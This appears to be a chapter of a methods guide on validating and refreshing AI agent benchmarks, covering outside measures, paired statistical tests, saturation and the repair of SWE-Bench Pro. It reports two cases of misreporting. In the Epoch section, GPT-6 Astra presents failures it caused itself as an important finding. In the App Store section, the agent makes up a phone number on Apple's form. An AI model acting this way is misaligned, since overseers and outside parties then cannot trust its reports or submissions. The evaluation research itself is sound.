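Developers could measure the effect of this training better than outsiders because they have copies of the model from before and after it. They could run both copies on the benchmark and on engineering tasks with a different format and grader. If training raised the benchmark score by 30 points and the score on the other tasks by 10, much of the benchmark gain may be specific to its format. But the other tasks may also be harder to improve on, so developers would need to test several kinds of outside task before estimating that share.

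## Comparing benchmark scores with work outside the benchmark

To find out whether a benchmark score means anything outside the benchmark, an evaluator must compare it with a second measurement. The comparison gives convergent evidence if the second measurement is another test of the same capability, and predictive evidence if it is the outcome people care about, such as the share of an agent's patches that a company's reviewers accept next month.

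### Choosing an outside measure

The best outside measure is the one closest to the decision being made. A company that wants an agent to fix bugs could record whether reviewers merge each patch, how long they spend correcting it, or whether the bug comes back. These measures can give different results, since a patch that needs ten minutes of correction still counts as a rejection by the first measure. The outside measure also shouldn't share the benchmark's weaknesses. Two benchmarks built from the same public Python projects may produce similar scores only because models have memorized both.

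An evaluator can pair the measure with benchmark scores in two ways. The first is to have people regrade the agent's benchmark solutions, so that any difference comes from the grading. The second is to give the same agents different work, which also tests whether their skill carries over, though a difference could then come from the tasks, the conditions or the grading. In the second design, the agents should keep the same model version, harness and budget. Choosing the benchmark before seeing the outcomes also helps, because someone who compares twenty benchmarks with the same results will probably find one that fits by luck.

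### Correlation among all models and among the best

Benchmark makers often point to a high correlation between their scores and some outside measure. A correlation of 0.9 across all models sounds like strong support, but buyers usually choose among the few best models, whose scores are close together. If the scatter around the trend is the same everywhere, the correlation among the best models is

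$r_{\text{top}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$

Here *r* is the correlation across all models, and *u* is the standard deviation of benchmark scores among the best models divided by the standard deviation among all models. If these are 5 and 25 points, *u* is 0.2, and a correlation of 0.9 across all models drops to 0.38 among the best.

Comparing two models shows the effect on a purchase. Suppose scores on the outside measure have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, and the scatter is normally distributed. A model that leads another by 50 points on the benchmark will almost certainly do better on the outside measure too, but one that leads by 5 points will do better only about 62% of the time.

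Release dates can also inflate a correlation. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two tests will correlate across several years of models, even if they measure different skills. It is fairer to compare models released within a few months of each other, or to test whether the benchmark predicts outcomes better than the release date does. But with only six models, a correlation of 0.38 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.9. Results for individual tasks are therefore more useful than one pair of averages per model.

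### Regrading patches by hand

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from hypothesis. The projects' developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. The model, running in a basic harness, passed the developers' hidden tests in 38% of its runs, with a 95% confidence interval of ±19 percentage points.

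The researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 passed the hidden tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one didn't implement the core function correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes per patch to finish the four that passed, and 42 minutes per patch across all 15.

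By these estimates, a patch that passed the tests left about a third of the original work to do. The agent could therefore be said to have done two thirds of the job even though none of the patches could be merged, but that figure ignores the time it takes to find out what is wrong. METR calls the time estimates very rough. Its own staff did the reviewing, and they didn't review any human patches for comparison. Both projects also have unusually high standards.

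METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) corrected several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 agent-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agents used five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them.

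METR divided the share of each model's patches that maintainers accepted by that 68%, so a model with 34% accepted scored 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' results were 24.2 percentage points below the automatic grader's on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

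The adjustment assumes that whatever made maintainers reject good human patches affected the agents' patches equally. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the baseline too high and the agents' adjusted results too low. But METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. METR also counted every patch that failed the automatic tests as a rejection. That seems reasonable, because maintainers reviewed 31 such patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where a valid patch had failed the tests.

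The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code. These were false passes of the kind that stronger tests also reveal. Other rejected patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Passing these patches is correct if the benchmark claims to measure whether an agent can fix the bug, but not if it claims to measure whether the patch can be merged. The tests also did not reveal that GPT-5's code was substantially worse in quality than the Anthropic models' code.

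The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the differences could come from the projects or from the reviewers. METR also found that the maintainers' results improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, but the evidence for this was weak. When the analysis included only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

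These results don't justify halving a current model's score. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and suspects better prompting would close much of it.

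### Freelance projects and professional tasks

Regrading can't show how an agent would do on other kinds of work. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three benchmarks designed to measure this directly.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 real freelance projects | 1,320 tasks that experts devised for 44 occupations | 480 tasks that bankers, consultants and lawyers devised |
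| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Grading | People compare the result with the freelancer's work | Experts compare the result with a professional's work | A model checks the result against a rubric |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has the strongest claim to realism because clients had already paid freelancers for every project, at an average of about $600. One project asks for a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, another for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. An agent succeeds if raters consider its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The makers chose projects whose results people can judge by eye or ear, so the set contains more design, video and audio work than research and writing.

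In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the work, according to Marketing AI Institute's *New Benchmark Shows AI Agents Perform Poorly When Automating Real Jobs*. The best SWE-bench Verified score was already above 74% around that time, so skill at fixing Python bugs predicted performance on these projects very poorly. By mid-2026 the best result was still under 5%, according to HRD's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

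A forecast made in June by extending the trend would have badly underestimated the November result. Scores on a test that requires professional quality across a whole project can stay near zero while agents improve at most of the parts, then rise quickly once agents can do the last few.

The harness also complicates comparisons over time. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had a one-hour limit and little of the software they needed. The makers later installed more software and extended the limit, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%, so those obstacles weren't the main reason for the low scores. Agents still had to use free substitutes for programs such as Photoshop in one setup, and in another they relied on a separate video model that often rendered text wrongly.

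GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, covers a much wider range of occupations but simplifies the conditions. In a typical task, the agent receives a customer's request and a price list and prepares a price quote for medical equipment. Experts then choose between the agent's result and a human professional's, or call it a tie. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% combines 60% wins and 14% ties. Someone had already decided what each task was, gathered the files and written a complete request, so the score doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 Pro could do 74% of those jobs.

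More than half of the GDPval tasks depend on web research, and some have become easier over time. One asks for a forecast of the energy market for the first half of 2025, but an agent can now look up what happened. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, publishes a version called GDPval-AA, in which Gemini 3 Pro compares models' results with each other. This is cheaper than hiring experts, but it can only rank the models, not show whether any of them matches a professional.

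Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, mainly for isolated tasks that a person delegates and then checks. None of the three lets the agent ask the client a question or revise its work after a complaint. APEX-Agents adds some mess with duplicate files and unrelated projects, but its makers also used models to make the tasks harder, so agents may have a lower pass rate on it than on ordinary work in the same professions.

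### Epoch AI's test on its own work

An organisation that tests agents on its own work doesn't have to guess what realistic work looks like. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly and checking repeatedly how well AI does them. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had about the same context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, one attempt per task and no human help.

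*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that work by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of an employee's quality requirements, the highest average among the models tested. Only a score of 100% would make it safe to hand over the task, and the unmet requirements can be the ones that matter most. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

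The November round included two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. They roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's tasks, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

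All six models would have scored 0% on a plain pass rate, which would have hidden the 17-point difference. Partial credit shows that difference, but it is a weaker measure of how much work Epoch could hand over, because someone still has to find and fix the remaining faults. An 82% draft could take longer to repair than a 65% one if its errors are harder to see.

The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends on how Epoch maintains the set. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the group drops each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready. The result is good evidence about the work Epoch hasn't yet handed over to AI, but it understates how much of the group's total work AI can do.

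Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a reason to be careful with outside measures that use a model as the judge, especially if the judge is related to a model under test.

### Publishing an app in a real store

Open-world evaluations take place entirely in a real setting. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. They made the programming easy because they wanted to test whether the agent could handle certificates, forms, a privacy policy and a review process it didn't control.

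The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a harness for long-running tasks. It had a Mac virtual machine, an email account, a GitHub account and an Apple developer account. Setup took about eight hours of staff time and $50. The team also made two dry runs that stopped before submission. They defined success as publication. They also counted the times a person had to step in and recorded whether the agent could have avoided each one.

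In the main run, the agent built a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app 10 days later. The run cost about $1,000 in total. The agent spent only $25 of that on building and submitting the app, and almost all of the rest on checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, it reorganised these checks without being asked, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

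People stepped in five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules, the team's own approval step or a crash in the harness. The fifth came when the agent couldn't find login details it had been given earlier. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that classifying the crash as an infrastructure problem was a judgment call.

The logs and the finished app showed problems that the success criterion missed. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for help. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its store screenshot has visible formatting errors, but Apple still approved it. A real-world outcome such as app store approval can therefore be a more lenient measure than a good benchmark.

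One success proves that the agent can publish an app under these conditions. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they announced the result, because people could use such agents to flood the store with apps. But a single success is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. At the 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate above 5%. Ten successes in ten attempts would raise that lower limit to about 74%, but they would cost nearly $10,000 at the same price each. Apple's reviewers raised no substantial objections, so the run didn't test whether the agent could respond to a rejection.

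### What fixed benchmarks do better

One argument for fixed benchmarks is that nobody can repeat the app experiment exactly. Apple's reviewers and forms change, and a future agent may find the published account of the experiment online and follow it. Kapoor and colleagues released their logs, so other researchers can check the team's conclusions, but they can't give a second agent the same test. With SWE-bench Verified, anyone can run two models on the same 500 tasks in the same harness and compare the results task by task.

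Repeatability also makes errors easier to find. Yu and colleagues could regrade old patches with stronger tests because the tasks and patches were still available in a standard form. In a realistic study, by contrast, outsiders may never find out if the experts misjudged the work.

The score for a piece of work can change as the outside world changes, even if the work doesn't. EverydayBench checks the claims in an agent's work against live web pages. When Huang and colleagues judged the same results again, the average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Prices and availability had changed, so the work was less useful by then. But if one agent were judged in March and another in April, the difference between their scores would partly reflect the delay.

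METR's maintainer study has some of both advantages because it used fixed tasks and saved patches but had people grade the patches instead of an automatic grader. Its cost limits how often anyone can repeat it. For most evaluators, it makes sense to run the benchmark on every new model and check a sample of the results by hand when a decision depends on them.

### Interpreting a disagreement

When a benchmark and an outside measure disagree, people tend to blame the benchmark. If the benchmark is unrepresentative, reweighting its tasks to match the outside work should reduce the gap, provided it contains enough tasks of the right types.

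The outside measure may also be noisy. In a study by Huang and colleagues, two people scored the same pieces of work, and their agreement was 0.642 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Random scoring errors weaken any correlation. If the benchmark has a reliability of 0.9 and the outside measure a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.67. A true correlation of 0.9 would then appear as 0.6, mostly because of noise in the outside measure.

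The maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of the human patches, perhaps because reviewers often disagree or because the projects' standards have risen since those patches were merged. Having several maintainers review each patch would help distinguish these explanations, since they would mostly reject the same patches if standards have risen and different ones if the rejections are random. METR divided the scikit-learn patches between two maintainers and had only one maintainer for each of the other projects, so its study can't show which explanation is right.

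The two measures may also be accurate but cover different capabilities. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and trading. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first even though it did badly at software engineering. On Epoch's tasks, it was 17 points behind Fable 5.2. Two earlier models showed a similar split within Epoch's index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

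Chance may still explain some of the 17 points. If the test had 11 tasks, as in October, and the gap between the two models varied by about 20 points from task to task, the average gap would have a standard error of 6 points, and luck would be an unlikely explanation for all of it. If the gap varied by 35 points, the standard error would be nearly 11. Running both models several times on each task would average out the variation between runs, but finding out whether Fable 5.2's lead extends beyond the few tasks Epoch chose would require more tasks. A research group with similar work has good reason to try Fable 5.2 first, but a chip designer would learn more from the chip-design results in GDPx than from either average.

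## Deciding when a benchmark no longer separates agents

People call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best agents. The word covers four conditions, each with its own remedy:

- Agents solve nearly all the tasks. Of the 54 benchmarks in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), 13 have best scores above 90%. Ranking the leaders on such a set requires harder tasks.
- The leaders are statistically tied, which can happen at any score. Separating them requires more tasks or more runs.
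- Most of the remaining failures come from broken tasks, which need repair.
- A pass mark hides differences in quality. A program that runs ten times faster than required gets the same credit as one that barely qualifies, so the grader has to record more than pass or fail.

A benchmark can meet several of these conditions at once. The leaders on SWE-bench Verified's public leaderboard are tied, with each leaving about a fifth of the tasks unsolved, and OpenAI found serious defects in 82 of the 500 tasks.

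### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 76.5% to 83.5%. Checking whether two agents' intervals overlap discards information, because agents tend to fail the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the agents task by task instead.

Suppose agent A solves 400 of 500 tasks and agent B solves 390.

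| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 365 | 35 |
| A fails | 25 | 75 |

The agents get the same result on 440 tasks, which say nothing about which agent is better. The other 60 split 35 to 25 in A's favour. If the agents were equally good, each of the 60 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about a quarter of the time. This is McNemar's test. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of tasks that only A and only B solve, the difference is significant at the 5% level when roughly

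$|b-c| \ge 1.96\sqrt{b+c}$

Here A leads by 10 tasks, which is below the threshold of 15.2, so the agents are tied. The 95% interval for this lead runs from −1 to 5 percentage points. Treating the scores as if they came from different tasks would widen it to −3 to 7.

Real leads are usually too small to be significant. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, applied this test to the top 30 submissions on SWE-bench Verified. Two neighbours on the leaderboard typically had different results on 61 tasks, but their total numbers of solved tasks differed by only one. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

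Removing the tasks that everyone solves doesn't help separate agents. Dropping the 440 shared results in the example would change the scores to 58% and 42%, but the evidence would still be a 35–25 split. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 tasks that divided the top 20, the spread in scores among the top 30 grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no neighbouring pair could be separated.

Adding tasks helps, but it can take thousands. By the formula in Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, an 80% chance of detecting A's 2-point lead requires about 2,350 tasks. Liu and colleagues estimate that neighbouring agents at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard would need a median of about 26,000 tasks of the same kind. They suggest adding tasks on which most disagreements favour the same agent. For one pair, about 900 tasks would be enough if 60% of the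 disagreements did so. But choosing tasks because A beats B on them decides the result in advance, so benchmark makers should choose new types of task using one group of agents and compare a different group on them.

Repeated runs reduce another source of noise, the variation between runs of the same agent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that an agent's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. In an example by Miller, the agent's chance of solving each task is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and running each task four times instead of once halves the variance of the score. More runs can't cut the variance in this example by more than two thirds, because the choice of tasks also contributes to it.

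### Tiers instead of ranks

Comparing every pair among ten agents takes 45 tests. If all ten were equally good, testing at the 5% level would still produce about two significant differences by chance. Holm's correction compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. Among the 435 pairs in the SWE-bench Verified top 30, Liu and colleagues found 194 significant differences before this correction and 41 after it.

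An evaluator can then group the results into tiers by going down the ranking and starting a new tier whenever an agent is significantly worse than the current tier's leader. For the top 30 agents, Liu and colleagues got tiers of 8, 12 and 10 without the correction, and tiers of 19 and 11 with it. A leaderboard that publishes tiers should therefore also publish the rule used to form them.

Agents in the same tier aren't necessarily equal, since the test may have been too weak to separate them. Rank intervals avoid hard boundaries between tiers by giving each agent a range of possible ranks. Under the method in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), an agent among 30 that is significantly worse than 2 others and better than 15 gets a range from 3rd to 15th. Neuhof and Benjamini warn against building these ranges by simply resampling the data. In their simulations, resampled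 ranges covered the true ranks only 66% of the time when models were tied, compared with 98% for ranges built from corrected tests.

All these methods can overstate precision if tasks come in related groups. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions, Kotawala found that the chance of detecting a difference was below 80% for 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in the top ten. Allowing for similarities between questions in the same subject raised this to 6 pairs. SWE-bench Verified may have the same problem because many of its tasks come from Django.

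### Grader errors larger than the gaps

In September 2024, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 percentage points and formed three tiers. By September 2026, according to Dong, Zhan and Hu, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed one. The test could detect a gap of about 6.3 points with 80% probability, but the largest gap between adjacent agents was 1.4 points. The agents had not exhausted the tasks, since each left at least a fifth unsolved and together they solved 91%. When Dong, Zhan and Hu resampled the tasks, the ten agents formed two tiers in 59% of the resamples, so the exact number of tiers is uncertain. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed one tier, and the seven OSWorld-Verified agents with usable data formed two.

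Grader errors add to the uncertainty because they differ between agents by more than the typical score gap between neighbours in the ranking. Regrading with the stronger tests from Yu and colleagues reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs with different scores. Deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random reversed about as many, which suggests that the original order was mostly noise.

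Among the top 30 agents, the stronger tests shrank the top tier from 23 agents to 5. Better grading can identify a group of leaders even if it can't rank them. Better grading should also come before any large expansion of the test set, because thousands of new tasks with equally weak tests would make the scores more precise without correcting what they measure.

### Pass marks that hide differences

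ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which a solution can always be improved. Its official contest score separates the top ten models into three tiers. Dong, Zhan and Hu regraded the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark. Five models then passed 39 of the 40, and the top ten became one tier. The regrading discarded the margin by which nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human.

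Raising the pass mark can separate newer models but leave older ones tied. When a run had to beat the contest winner to pass, the top ten among models released after 2025 split into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every problem. A pass mark tuned to separate the earlier models left the later ones tied. However, the experiment kept the tasks fixed, and a real new version of a benchmark would also bring new tasks, which could help.

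Dong, Zhan and Hu propose a graded score instead:

$s = G \cdot \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$

*G* is 1 if the work passes a basic validity check and 0 if it doesn't. *J* is the measured quantity, such as running time, and $J_{\text{base}}$ and $J_{\text{ref}}$ are its values for a baseline and a strong reference. If the baseline takes 80 seconds and the reference 20, a program that takes 40 seconds scores 0.5, one that takes 20 scores 1 and one that takes 5 scores 2. The logarithm gives each halving of the time the same credit. Without it, a few tasks dominate the score, as on ALE-Bench, where 5% of tasks supplied 79% of a linear score. The limit of 3 keeps any one task from counting too much.

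The graded score restored three tiers on ALE-Bench, but its effect elsewhere was mixed.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers with pass/fail | Tiers with graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (speeding up numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (speeding up real projects) | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (Kaggle competitions) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |

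Pass/fail scores already separated the leading agents on SWE-fficiency and MLE-bench, so graded credit could recover little additional separation. On a set of tasks from METR, only 3.7% of runs beat the reference. Graded credit also requires tests that measure a quantity. Dong, Zhan and Hu sampled 20 to 30 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench and found none whose test compares a quantity with a threshold. For bug fixing, graded credit would require a different kind of task.

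In 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, the test measures a number, checks it against a limit and discards it. One such task asks the agent to speed up a database query, and the number is the running time. Dong, Zhan and Hu reran 13 of these tasks and saved the numbers. On a task about investment portfolios, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every time, but Claude's median program ran 10.9 times faster than the original, while the others' ran only 1.3 times faster. With three runs per task, the evidence for an overall ranking was weak. Whether the extra speed should count depends on what the benchmark is claimed to measure, since a faster query has little practical value when no one is waiting for the result.

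### Two studies of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) surveys 60 text-based benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models are tied near the highest score that seems attainable, and stagnated when they are tied for other reasons. Its saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the score gap between the first and fifth models divided by the gap's standard error, so a value near 1 means a tie. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation.

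In practice, the index measures only whether the top models are tied, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. It also depends heavily on an assumption about noise. To keep very large test sets from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of tasks with its square root, which treats 500 tasks as about 22. If the first and fifth models score 80% and 75% on 500 tasks, the index is 0.85 (high) with the square root and 0.03 (low) with the actual number of tasks. When Akhtar and colleagues tested this change, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order remained similar. The ranking of benchmarks is therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

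A benchmark's age and test-set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of size comes partly from how the saturation index is calculated, since more tasks mean a smaller standard error. Private test sets seemed to give no protection against saturation, but only four of the benchmarks had them. Keeping tasks private mainly prevents agents from being exposed to them beforehand, and agents can still end up with tied scores without cheating.

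Liu and colleagues studied only the SWE-bench family, but they had each submission's result on every task. On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten submissions all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed another 51, so their results differed on only 164. Across all 134 submissions, 94% of the tasks separated some agents. On the original 2,294-task set, where scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 pairs of neighbouring submissions differed significantly. A benchmark can therefore be saturated for one group of agents and useful for another. The Verified submissions date from 2023 to 2025, so these counts don't cover the newest models.

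Liu and colleagues doubt that broken tasks explain most of the shared results. Before any of these agents existed, annotators expected 33% of the 51 unsolved tasks to take over an hour, and none of the 285 solved tasks to take more than four hours. This shows that the unsolved tasks are harder, but hard tasks can be broken too. Tasks that require larger changes also give the hidden tests more unstated details to check, so only an audit of the 51 tasks could settle the question.

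### Other uses for a saturated set

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues argue against replacing a benchmark as soon as its leaders tie. They studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the published code. High scores made the benchmark easier to audit, because weaker agents had never got far enough to reveal many of its flaws. The researchers found 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts. On the repaired set of 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and the next four each scored 97.4%.

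Agents with those scores still differed widely in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. The harness also still affected scores. GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 51.3% in the CORE-Agent harness. When Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents repeatedly and asked how confident they were, the agents' average confidence was 32.1%, but they succeeded 93% of the time. Their confidence also identified failures no better than chance, so it wouldn't help someone decide which results to check.

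Cost comparisons on a public test set can be misleading because a model trained on the public code may finish much faster than it would on private code. Prices also change, so a report should give token counts along with dollar costs.

A saturated set can still rank weaker systems. Liu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified provides 2.3 times as much information about a middling submission as about one in the top ten. A team building a small, cheap model can use the benchmark to track progress long after the largest models have tied.

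### Choosing a remedy

The evaluator should first ask whether the decision requires a ranking. If the top agents are tied, a company can pick the cheapest of them, provided its score is good enough. If the ranking matters, the evaluator should look for broken tasks first, because they distort every other check. A harder replacement benchmark needs the same audit, since SWE-Bench Pro turned out to have many of the defects of the benchmark it was meant to replace.

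*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) distinguishes partial retirement, which corrects or removes a benchmark's faulty parts, from full retirement, which suits a benchmark whose task no longer matters or whose design assumptions no longer hold. It recommends a public notice that names the affected version, gives the reasons and a timetable, suggests an alternative, and explains how to interpret old scores.

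| Action | When to choose it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | An audit finds that many remaining failures, or many passes, are grading errors | Fix or remove the tasks, regrade saved runs where possible and publish a new version |
| Regrade | Passing solutions differ in a quality that users care about | Record the quantity and give graded credit, with cost reported separately |
| Add tasks | The tasks are sound, but the leaders are tied and the decision depends on a gap too small to detect | Calculate the number needed from the tasks on which agents disagree; publish tiers until then |
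| Replace | Agents solve nearly all of a sound set, and the leaders still need ranking | Build and audit harder tasks; keep the old set for cost, reliability and weaker systems |
| Retire | The task no longer matters, or nobody can repair the defects or exposure at a reasonable cost | Stop reporting new scores, publish a notice and archive the tasks and runs |

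## Refreshing the test set

Benchmark makers can refresh a test set by repairing its tasks, continuing to collect new ones, having experts write original tasks and keeping them private, generating or altering tasks with a program, or building a harder version. Repair corrects the grades but leaves the solutions public, so it does not reduce exposure. New tasks can reduce exposure, but they bring new defects and may test something slightly different.

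| Method | Steps | Main cost | Protection against exposure | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Audit every task, edit or discard the faulty ones, have someone solve the edited versions | Expert hours | None | Instructions become more detailed than real requests; weak tests survive |
| Continuous collection | Find recent fixes, build environments and run the tests automatically | Rerunning every model on each batch | Good until developers train newer models | Batches differ in difficulty; people check few tasks |
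| Private original tasks | Experts write the task, solution and grader; reviewers check them; most stay hidden | Expert hours for every task | Strong while the tasks stay secret | Sets are small, and outsiders can't check them |
| Generated or altered tasks | A program varies existing tasks or code; people check a sample | Low per task, apart from the checking | Depends on whether the answer is new too | A variant may test a different capability |
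| Harder version | Choose a source of difficulty, then write and audit new tasks and graders | As much as a new benchmark | Depends on where the tasks come from | Defects and vagueness can pass for difficulty |

### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues released SWE-Bench Pro V2 in October 2026, three months after OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the original. They reviewed all 731 public tasks, discarded 89 and kept 642. They repaired 391 of the remaining tasks individually and changed the other 251 only through improvements to the shared grading software.

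The work took three rounds. The team first repaired 40 of the packaged environments that agents work in, some of which contained leaked test files. An automated audit then flagged 387 tasks for problems such as instructions that didn't match the tests. Engineers revised these tasks in batches until about 700 of the 731 tasks passed.

The third round used two more audits. In one, a model compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution without running anything. In the other, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 attempted every task, and a model judged whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. Together the audits flagged 200 tasks, including 39 that the document comparison missed because some faults show up only when a strong agent submits sensible code and still fails.

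Twenty-three engineers then ruled on every flag, spending 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task. If a hidden test checks a behaviour that the developers' fix added, the instruction has to state that behaviour, but not how the fix achieves it. In a task from the security scanner vuls, for example, agents had to use an app's folder name if its real name was unreadable. Two of the agents did this and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. The repaired instruction adds that the agent should remove the `.app` ending.

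The engineers never changed a test to fit an instruction, because that would change what the benchmark measures. When the tests were at fault, they usually discarded the task.

A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference solution, then implemented each edited instruction from the text alone. The edit went into V2 only if this solution passed the hidden tests. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, the separate repair of the same benchmark, had models attempt the edited tasks instead. This is cheaper, but a model that has memorized the original fix could pass even if the instruction is still incomplete.

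The repairs removed many false failures. Before the repairs, every agent configuration had failed 18 of 27 tasks whose instructions the engineers later corrected. All the leading systems now solve 15 of the tasks.

V2 does much less about false passes. The engineers wrote almost no new tests, so they repaired only one of the 34 tasks whose main recorded defect was weak tests and discarded the other 33. More weak tests probably remain, since OpenAI's engineers had marked this as the main defect in about 69 of the original tasks. The added requirements also make the instructions even less like the short requests that developers give agents at work.

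### Scores on the repaired set

Dan and colleagues ran 11 systems on V2 with no internet access except the connection to the model. The results below are for six of them.

| System | All 642 tasks | 51 Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

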